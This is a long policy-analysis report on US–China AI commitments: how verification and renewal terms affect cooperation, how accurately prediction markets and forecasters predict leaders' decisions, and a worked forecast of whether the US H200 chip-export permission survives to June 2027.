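| Chance of catching a cheat each round | *d*(1 − *h*) must be at least | Highest tolerable *h* |
|---|---|---|
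| 100% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.91 | None; cooperation fails |

Better verification allows each side to deal with a less reliable partner. How much verification is possible depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors can count missiles, and with access they could probably count the chips in a data centre. They could hardly check whether a human took part in a decision to launch an attack, because a general could add or remove that step by changing the software or the orders. The chance of detecting a breach of the Shenzhen understanding is close to zero, so fear of punishment cannot keep it in force, but it will last if neither side wants to break it.

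The incident channel has a similar problem, since a government that hides an accident with one of its models may never be found out. Verification also carries risks. Inspections of data centres could reveal military or commercial secrets, and a false accusation could end a deal that both sides were keeping, which raises *h*. The Iran deal showed that even a government that complies and passes its inspections can lose an agreement after an election in the other country.

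Ratification can reduce the risk that a later president will abandon an agreement. A president who needs two-thirds of the Senate has to win over the other party, whose next president then has less reason to leave. The INF Treaty, which the Senate approved almost unanimously, lasted 31 years, while the United States left the unratified Iran deal in under three. Part of that difference arises because an agreement that can win 67 votes is already popular. Ratification also does little to stop a determined president, as the INF withdrawal showed. Chinese ratification would give Americans little reassurance, because China's legislature rarely refuses the leadership anything. The Senate might also take years to consider a treaty on a technology that changes every few months.

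Short renewals suit fast-moving technology better. If each side can review the other's conduct every three months instead of every year, a cheat gains only three months' advantage before the other side responds. A partner with a 44 per cent chance of dropping out each year is right at the limit of what the basic game allows. Over three months, that chance falls to about 13.5 per cent and *d* rises from 0.9 to about 0.97. Multiplying *d* by the chance that the partner stays then gives 0.84, far above the required 0.5. This works only if cheating is detected within three months, so short renewals still need verification.

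Each renewal is also a chance for the deal to lapse or for one side to demand something extra. Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in 2021 only two days before it was due to expire. In September 2026 Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by just two months, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a short extension makes it easy to tie an unrelated AI commitment to the next round of bargaining over tariffs or chips. If both sides know the final date, neither has a reason to comply in the last round. Neither can then expect to be rewarded for complying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the whole agreement can fall apart. Automatic renewal unless one side gives notice would avoid a fixed last round and keep the benefit of regular reviews.

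Leaders can also hand the work to technical bodies that meet whether or not the leaders are on good terms. Specialists could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, test the channel every month and keep a shared record of alerts. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to the Associated Press. The two governments also plan a memorandum on military crisis communications, which could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing if they choose to include AI.

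But officials can keep talking only if their leaders let them. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The INF Treaty's technical commission met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the disputed Russian missile but did not settle the matter. Technical bodies are better at preventing misunderstandings than at stopping a government that has decided to break or leave an agreement.

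Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The incident channel would be more likely to last if they issued a joint text naming the offices responsible for it than if they issued another statement of principle, because officials could then test the channel without waiting for the next summit.

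## How accurately forecasters predict leaders' decisions

People now publish probabilities and bet on whether two leaders will sign a deal or one will order a military strike. Forecasters are very good at predicting interest rates, which committees set on fixed dates, and much worse at predicting strikes and tariffs. These questions differ in more than who decides, so the gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show that one-person rule is erratic, though it seems to support that view.

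### Interest rates

A central bank is a good example of deciding by procedure, because its committee chooses among a few possible interest rates and often hints at its choice for weeks beforehand.

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) studied bets on the US Federal Reserve's decisions. On Kalshi, a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70 per cent. From 2022 to mid-2025, the outcome traders considered most likely the day before each Federal Reserve meeting was right every time. Futures contracts, the usual guide to interest rates, did slightly worse, entirely because of the September 2024 meeting, when the Federal Reserve made an unusually large cut. According to *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026), that was the only meeting in the period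 that other forecasters got wrong.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, with Good Judgment's panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over 25 meetings of four central banks, the panel's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.102, against 0.126 for Polymarket. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the panel scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells forecasts and benefits from the result, and 25 meetings is a small sample. Still, both sides forecast the same decisions on the same days, which is rare in this field.

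These scores are hard to compare with others because each forecast covered three outcomes (raise, hold or cut), and the squared errors for the three can be either added or averaged. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcomes probabilities of 15, 80 and 5 per cent, and the bank holds. The squared errors are 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.065 and average 0.022, so the same forecast can look three times as good when the errors are averaged.

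### Strikes, ceasefires and talks

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, come closest to comparing the two kinds of decision. They studied 51 central-bank decisions and 208 unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket, and counted an event as predicted if its most heavily traded contract cost at least 50 cents. A day ahead, traders had predicted all 51 central-bank decisions but only 56 per cent of the geopolitical events. A week ahead, the figures were 98 and 43 per cent.

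The geopolitical events varied a great deal:

| Type of event | Number | Median probability the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 97% |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 76% |
| Military strikes | 49 | 32% |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 32% |

Leaders take part in all of these events, so a leader's involvement alone does not make an event hard to predict. Two governments have to prepare for talks, and outsiders can often see them doing so, while a strike may depend on secrecy. Ceasefires also need the consent of both sides, yet traders found them as hard to predict as strikes.

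Much of the difficulty was in predicting timing. The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, traders had put the chance of a strike at 20 per cent by the end of February, 63 per cent by the end of March and 75 per cent by the end of the year. If a strike came that year, they therefore saw a 27 per cent chance (20 divided by 75) that it would come by the end of February. They expected Trump to attack, but not so soon. By the day before the strike, they had lowered their estimate for February to 7 per cent. In January they had made the opposite mistake, putting the chance of a strike by the end of that month as high as 78 per cent when none came.

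Across all such sets of deadlines, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, while the rest concerned whether it would. A company worried about a sudden export ban should therefore be wary of treating a high probability of a ban this year as a warning that one will come next week.

Traders did better on the American strike on Iran in June 2025. Many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility, while prediction markets implied a 58 per cent chance by the end of the week, according to CFR's *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets*. That forecast has a squared error of 0.18. However, the bombers were already on their way by then, so the markets gave little early warning.

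### Tariffs, AI rules and Trump's words

A student analysis of 2025 tariff questions on Polymarket, Policy Interns' *Betting on Trade*, judged six of nine predictions accurate. It also gives the average price for each question, and eight of the nine had a yes-or-no answer, so we can score them:

| Question | Average probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% tariff on China in Trump's first 100 days | 13% | Yes | 0.76 |
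| Higher tariffs on Mexico before May | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| US–China trade deal before June | 37% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Large tariffs in the first six months | 61% | Yes | 0.15 |
| Tariffs on Mexico removed before May | 33% | No | 0.11 |
| Tariffs on Canada removed before May | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Tariffs on the EU in the first 100 days | 71% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Tariffs on China removed before May | 7% | No | 0.005 |

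The average squared error is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to every question. Scoring each day's price separately could only raise it, because variation around the average price adds to the error. Traders mostly underestimated how far Trump would go. Anyone who had learned from his first term that he often backs down could have made the same mistake. But the eight questions overlap and cover only a few months, so one wrong belief about Trump could have made several forecasts wrong.

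Traders were more accurate on a later tariff question. Asterisk (2026) reports that they gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance that the United States and China would reach a tariff agreement before a 90-day deadline in August 2025, and the two countries did reach one in time.

Polymarket also ran a market on the AI order whose signing Trump cancelled in May 2026. *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* opened on 4 May and stood at 12 per cent about two weeks before the deadline. Trump signed the order on 2 June, two days after the deadline, so the forecast has a squared error of only 0.01. If he had signed it on 21 May as planned, and it had met the market's rules, the error would have been 0.77. The traders may have been right for the wrong reason, since hardly anyone had foreseen the phone calls that stopped the signing. They had bet only about $63,000 at the time of that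 forecast, so the price may not have reflected much expertise.

The rules required a federal process for reviewing the public release of models, so it was unclear whether a voluntary framework would count. Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting, has a question with a similar problem, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. In July 2026, a month after Trump signed the order, forecasters gave only a 21 per cent chance of such a law or order in 2026, evidently because they doubted that his order qualified.

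Questions about chip exports can depend on the decisions of one government or two. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* depended on Washington giving permission before 14 March 2026, which it did not do. A market on whether H200 chips would be *delivered* to China before 2027 also depended on Beijing. Octagon AI listed that market's price at 80 per cent in June, when Chinese customs was still blocking the chip. Forecasts of US–China AI agreements seem to have no published score.

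Kalshi has studied its own accuracy across 2.3 million bets from 2021 to mid-2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reports a Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Accuracy was highest for elections and economic indicators, and lower for sports and for the words Trump would use in public. The result about Trump's words fits the idea that individuals are hard to predict, but it is weak evidence about policy, because a president can improvise a speech without changing any export rule, and forecasters who understand his aims may still not know which words he will choose.

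### Experts and role-players

Before these markets grew, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested other ways of predicting decisions in conflicts. They gave people disguised descriptions of real disputes and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list. Green published the first comparison, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, in 2002, and he and Armstrong published *Structured analogies for forecasting* in 2007.

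| Method | Conflicts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Research participants using unaided judgement | 6 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 6 | 37% |
| Research participants acting out the dispute in groups | 6 | 64% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 8 | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 8 | 46% |

The experts' unaided judgement was almost no better than guessing, which would have been right about 28 per cent of the time on the eight conflicts. In the structured method, experts listed similar past disputes, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. Experts who could think of at least two such disputes, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 per cent of the time.

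Green and Armstrong later asked people to think carefully about each party's role in a conflict without acting it out. In *Role thinking* (2011), naval postgraduate students who did this predicted the decisions correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for groups who acted out the same conflicts. This suggests that imagining what a leader wants is not enough to predict their decisions reliably. What the other side does, and how the leader responds, also seem to matter.

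The disputes included a pay claim by nurses and a company takeover, and few involved a head of government. Participants also chose from outcomes the researchers had written, but someone forecasting AI policy may not think of the right option. Few people would have listed a 15 per cent payment to the government as a likely condition for selling Nvidia's chips.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, professional analysts disagreed about whether it would. American and French officials could both see the Russian troops at the border. Six days before the invasion, Joe Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to attack. French intelligence thought an invasion would be so costly that Putin would choose something else, as General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards. The French were right that an invasion would be costly, but Putin ordered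 it anyway. The Americans also had secret information about Russian plans, so their correct forecast does not show that they understood Putin better.

### AI forecasting systems

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting, but the published scores on political questions are for models that are already out of date. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models questions from Polymarket without any news or web search. These are the scores for four Claude models from 2025:

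| Model | Politics (48–64 questions) | Geopolitics (28–34 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 0.179 | 0.102 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.147 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.219 | 0.229 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 | 0.138 |

Across all subjects, the four models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the same base rate for every question would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only slightly better than that. The geopolitics scores are too uncertain to rank the models. Opus 4.6 did far worse than the older Opus 4.1 on the same 34 questions, but about five confident mistakes would account for the gap. Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training data ran to January 2026 and some of the questions had been settled by then.

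A system that can search for news should do better than one that can't. Asterisk reported that in October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated AI would match the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. In August 2026, Hoffman, citing the institute, said Kalshi's prices were about as accurate as superforecasters and more accurate than leading AI models. Neither claim is specifically about leaders' decisions.

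### Why raw scores mislead

Comparing scores from different sets of questions can give a false picture of progress. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists results from a 2024 benchmark on which superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best AI models between 0.122 and 0.136 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, scored 0.227 in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which used questions from Kalshi. Its score was worse because the questions were different, not because AI forecasting had declined.

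The same problem affects comparisons between leaders and agencies, because people mostly write questions about a leader when the answer is in doubt. Asterisk counted 196 markets on tariff policy alone, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that "a random unpredictable US president" has been very good for the industry. Here are invented figures for two sets of questions:

| | Agency rules | A leader's threats |
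|---|---|---|
| How often the event happens | 5% | 40% |
| Score from always giving that base rate | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| Forecaster's score | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Reduction in error | 16% | 38% |

The forecaster's raw score is much worse when predicting the leader's decisions, but the forecaster improves more on the base rate, so detailed knowledge is more useful for those predictions.

Counting correct answers can be even more misleading. In 2025 Polymarket reported that the outcome its prices rated most likely a month ahead proved correct 90.4 per cent of the time. But 74 per cent of its yes-or-no markets end in "no", so someone who always said "no" would look fairly accurate while missing every strike, tariff and ban. Fan and colleagues therefore count how many of the events that happened had a high price beforehand. That measure doesn't penalise false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicted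 a strike would get a perfect score on strikes.

Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that prices in political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket are too close to 50 per cent. Le estimates that, two days to a week before a Kalshi market closes, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 82 per cent in a political market, compared with 71 per cent in a financial one. Some of the apparent uncertainty about politics is therefore excessive caution by traders. But Le's political category includes elections as well as policy, so the same correction may not apply to a question about one president's next decision.

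Insider trading distorts the comparison in the other direction. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, 2026). Fan and colleagues also cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the February strike on Iran hours before it happened. Such trades can make a price more accurate without making the leader any easier for outsiders to predict. The risk is greatest for what *ForesightFlow* (2026) describes as state actions that become public only when a government announces them or carries them out, and many personalised decisions fit that description.

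Traders predicted 56 per cent of geopolitical events a day ahead and 78 per cent a minute ahead. Insider trading may partly explain the increase, but the researchers may also have missed news that had already appeared.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of forecasts by type of decision. Fan and colleagues compare scheduled events with unscheduled ones. The central banks in their study had to announce something on a known date, while a government can put off a strike indefinitely. Le sorts markets by subject, as does Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which tracks more than 23,000 political markets in 15 categories. None of the three studies records whether a leader or an agency made the decision.

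A fair test would start with a list of possible decisions drawn up in advance, including ones too dull for betting sites to offer. Researchers would classify each as personalised or bureaucratic according to who was expected to decide, without seeing the forecasts or results. They would then match decisions of the two types by subject, deadline, number of options and base rate. For example, they could pair a licence change that the White House is considering with one that the Commerce Department is handling through its usual process. The same forecasters would predict both at the same time, using only public information, and the researchers would measure how far they beat the base rate on each type.

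The test would also need many questions. Suppose squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the true gap between the two types is 0.05. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of questions needed of each type is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.05²

or about 390. Matching the pairs well would reduce that number, but questions that all depend on the same trade negotiations would raise it. The United States has made only about a dozen major chip decisions since October 2022, so researchers would have to include tariffs, sanctions and other policies, and then judge how well the results apply to AI.

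## Working out a forecast for one AI commitment

Comparing leaders with agencies takes hundreds of questions, but a company or ministry usually needs the answer to only one. One example is whether the American rule that lets Nvidia apply to sell its H200 chip to China will last. As of 5 December 2026, the method below gives the rule about a 73 per cent chance of standing, in the same direction, until 5 June 2027. Some inputs are counts, and others are judgements that a reader may want to change.

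### Wording the question

The first step is to specify which sales the question covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (a measure combining speed and numerical precision) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. A chip that Nvidia designs next year to fit the same limits would not, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

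Whether Chinese companies can buy the H200 also depends on where the chips are going. BIS reviews applications case by case if the chips are going to China or Macau, but it still presumes it will refuse if they are going to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia.

A better question is whether BIS will keep reviewing applications to export the H200 to China case by case, without interruption, until 5 June 2027. A return to presumed refusal would count as a reversal, and so would a ban by statute or a letter to Nvidia with the same effect. The letter must count because the H20 ban began with one, which a question that relied on published regulations would have missed. A higher fee or a tighter cap on volume would not count, because it would only revise the rule. Refusing individual licences would not count either, although refusing all of them would have much the same effect as a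 ban.

A forecast question about a temporary measure should distinguish expiry from reversal. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. If officials do nothing, the rule comes back into force as scheduled, without BIS reversing the suspension. The answer to "Will BIS reverse the suspension?" could then be no, even though the answer to "Will the Affiliates Rule be in force on 11 January?" is yes.

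### From announcement to delivery

Suppose that on 9 December 2025, the day after Trump announced the H200 sales, a forecaster wanted to know whether the chips would reach China in large numbers by the following July. Three things had to happen, and each probability has to assume that the step before it has succeeded:

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| BIS publishes a rule | 0.85 |
| Commerce grants licences, given a rule | 0.80 |
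| The chips arrive in quantity, given licences | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.34 |

No single step looks unlikely, but the chance that all three succeed is only about a third. The first two steps succeeded. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The third step failed, and few chips had arrived by July.

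For the legal question, the announcement and the regulation are already in the past, so what remains is the chance that nobody reverses them.

### Estimating a reversal rate from a few cases

If a government has reversed itself four times in 20 months, the raw rate is 0.2 reversals a month. If that rate stays constant, the chance of no reversal in six months is e^(−0.2 × 6), or 0.30. But four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a government with half that true rate could still have reversed itself four times by chance.

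The usual remedy is to *shrink* the estimate towards a prior, which is what the forecaster would have believed before seeing the record. The forecaster treats a prior of one reversal in 12 months as an extra year of observation. Adding it to the record gives five reversals in 32 months, or 0.16 a month.

The forecaster also has to allow for the true rate being higher or lower than that. Suppose the record has *k* reversals in *t* months and the prior is worth *a* reversals in *b* months. If uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution, the standard choice for this problem, the chance of no reversal in the next *h* months is

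((t + b) / (t + b + h))^(k + a)

Here that is (32/38)^5, or 0.42. Using a fixed rate of 0.16 would have given 0.39. Uncertainty about the rate raises the answer because a rate below the expected one increases the chance of survival by more than a rate equally far above it reduces that chance.

The main count of American chip decisions has four reversals in the 22.5 months since Trump's inauguration. With the same prior, the chance of six months without one is (34.5/40.5)^5, or 0.45. A strict definition of a reversal reduces the count to two and raises the chance to 0.62, while a broad definition increases the count to six and lowers the chance to 0.33.

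### Choosing comparable cases

But 0.45 is the chance that *no* American chip control is reversed before June, and the question is only about the H200 rule. Using 0.45 for that rule alone would be far too pessimistic about its chance of surviving.

If we count each control separately, there were four reversals in a combined 86 months. At that rate, a typical control has a 74 per cent chance of lasting six months.

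The H200 rule is better compared with the other times the administration relaxed its policy, because all four reversals loosened a control and the H200 rule is one of them. The administration also stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, let the H20 return and suspended the Affiliates Rule. These three decisions and the H200 approval have been in place for a combined total of about 59 months. None was reversed on the main count. The broad count, which includes the new licensing rules of November 2026, has one reversal.

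| Comparison | Record | Six-month survival, raw rate | Six-month survival, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chip policy | 4 reversals in 22.5 months | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| A typical control | 4 in 86 months | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| A loosening, main count | 0 in 59 months | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A loosening, broad count | 1 in 59 months | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Shrinking matters most in the third row. There are no reversals on record, so the raw rate implies that the rule is certain to survive. That isn't credible after a month in which the administration tightened its chip policy.

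The last two rows depend on only four decisions, made by one administration during one long negotiation with Beijing. The H20 and H200 permissions overlap, because the January rule also covers weaker chips. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the formula's estimate.

### Dates, advisers and Beijing

A constant rate treats every month alike, but the next three are unusually crowded:

| Date | Event |
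|---|---|
| December 2026 | Congress considers chip restrictions in the annual defence bill |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire |
| 19 January | Public comment closes on the November chip rule |
| 27 January | China's suspension of some controls on dual-use exports expires |
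| About 17 February | Data centres serving Chinese companies need licences |

No federal election is due before June, so the most predictable cause of American reversals is absent.

Congress has moved quickly towards limiting chip sales to China. Reuters reported on 13 November that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Three weeks later, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export bills to the defence bill. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. As described, it would not restrict the H200.

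The final text could go further and stop H200 sales. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the chip provisions stay in the bill, a 90 per cent chance that it then becomes law by June, and a 6 per cent chance that the law also stops H200 sales. Multiplying the three gives about 5 per cent. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain with Congress, which is a reason not to set the third probability at zero.

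The truce poses a similar risk. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, quotes Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS, who thinks the leaders may negotiate up to the January deadline. If they then extend the truce two months at a time, they will need three extensions before June. If each has a 93 per cent chance of success, the truce has about a 20 per cent chance of breaking down. If there is a one in four chance that Trump would respond to a breakdown by ending H200 sales, that adds another 5 percentage points to the risk. Earlier loosenings stayed in place through two truce deadlines, so this may count some of the same risk twice.

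Opponents of H200 sales now have better access to the president than supporters do. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the best-known advocate of the sales, and he spent the first week of December answering questions in Congress. Treasury and the National Security Council, which wanted tighter controls, wrote the November rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls that rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Yet Treasury and the Council left the H200 permission in place when they could have ended it. That is better evidence than any guess about who now influences Trump, and it roughly cancels the effect of Huang's departure.

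Beijing's behaviour is also mixed evidence. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which gives Washington a reason to avoid another provocation. But on 24 November China extended its suspension of some dual-use controls to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), so it was probably not preparing to retaliate immediately.

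Chinese customs officers have been blocking the chips, which may make the rule more likely to survive, because few American politicians will fight over sales that barely happen. If H200s started arriving in large numbers, a forecaster should lower the odds that the rule survives.

### The forecast under each view

The three views differ on which past cases are comparable. If one-person rule is erratic, the direction of earlier reversals doesn't help predict the next one, and the H200 rule is as vulnerable as any other control. If Trump is easy to read, the right comparison is the times he has loosened controls himself, because he has consistently preferred to sell weaker chips. Someone who emphasises institutions and circumstances would point to Morrison Foerster's description of BIS expanding controls since 2022 "in fits and starts", use the broad count, and perhaps double the estimated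 risks from Congress and the truce.

| View | Starting estimate | Chance of escaping the two added risks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person rule is erratic | 0.74 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.67 |
| A single leader is easy to read | 0.92 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Institutions and circumstances dominate | 0.85 | 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the average is 0.73. Giving the third view half the weight lowers it only to 0.72, so the weights matter little here, and much less than the choice of comparison cases.

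The weights should change slowly as forecasts resolve. After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies each view's weight by the probability of that outcome under that view, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the rule survives until June, the weight on the view that Trump is easy to read would rise from 33 to 38 per cent. If the rule is reversed, that weight would fall to 21 per cent. It would take many questions to show which view produces the best forecasts.

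### How far ahead to forecast, and how often to update

Using the broad count of loosenings, and leaving out the added risks from Congress and the truce, the chances of survival fall with time as follows:

| Horizon | This permission survives | No reversal anywhere in chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 87% |
| 3 months | 92% | 66% |
| 6 months | 85% | 45% |
| 1 year | 73% | 22% |
| 2 years | 56% | 7% |

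Forecasts of personalised decisions usually need wider ranges because the rate of reversals is so uncertain. For chip policy as a whole, the middle 90 per cent of plausible rates runs from 0.06 to 0.27 reversals a month, so the chance of six months without a reversal could be anywhere from 20 to 71 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, the same uncertainty is a reason to avoid forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent.

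Short forecast horizons and frequent updates help when a policy can change without a draft, as export rules can. Monthly updates would be a sensible minimum for the H200 forecast, with extra ones after the Miami summit, the defence bill and 10 January.

Suppose the Treasury Secretary publicly calls for an end to H200 sales, and such a statement is four times as likely if a reversal is coming as if it is not. Before the statement, the odds of reversal are 27 to 73, or 0.37. Multiplying by four gives 1.48, so the chance that the rule survives falls from 73 to 40 per cent. If the January deadlines pass without news and the rule still stands in early March, the forecast for June should rise to about 90 per cent.

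Some decisions that depend on one leader can still be forecast confidently, as Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order could be once he had won the election. A leader's temperament also matters little once the leader no longer controls the decision. If the Blackwell ban becomes law without a presidential waiver, Trump could not lift it alone, and a forecaster could safely put the chance that it lasts until June above 95 per cent. Conversely, even a rule that an agency wrote with great care may call for a less confident forecast just before an election.

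### Using the forecast

A Chinese AI laboratory could design its next training run for H200s alone or write software that also runs on Huawei's chips. In this example, with invented values, the first plan is worth 100 if the H200s arrive and −20 if they do not, and the second is worth 70 either way. The first plan is better only if the chance of getting the H200s exceeds 75 per cent, so at 73 per cent the choice looks close.

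But 73 per cent is the chance that the American rule survives, and the laboratory needs the chips to arrive. If Commerce grants licences 90 per cent of the time, and Chinese customs lets large numbers of chips in 15 per cent of the time, the chance of large deliveries is 0.73 × 0.9 × 0.15, or about 10 per cent. The laboratory should clearly choose the portable software.

A ministry can often wait. Most of the dated risks fall before the end of January, so an allied government deciding whether to copy the American rule would learn a great deal by waiting eight weeks. If it has to act now, it could put the chip thresholds in a regulation that a minister can amend, rather than in a statute.

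Malaysia's government faces the same problem with the November rule. That rule requires a licence when Chinese companies get more than 12 million units of processing performance from one data centre or a linked group, about as much as 570 chips at the top of the H200 rule's range provide. A data centre that has an American owner and provides Chinese companies with less than that should avoid both new licence requirements. It would earn less from Chinese companies, but it could keep operating whether Washington enforced the rule, tightened its licensing or dropped it.

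A treaty negotiator should be wary of trading something permanent for H200 access, which has only about a 56 per cent chance of lasting two years, even before allowing for Congress and the truce. Trading one reversible step for another would be safer, as would asking for 90 days' notice of any change. The negotiator could also keep the AI incident channel out of the chip talks, so that a reversal on the H200 would not end the channel too.
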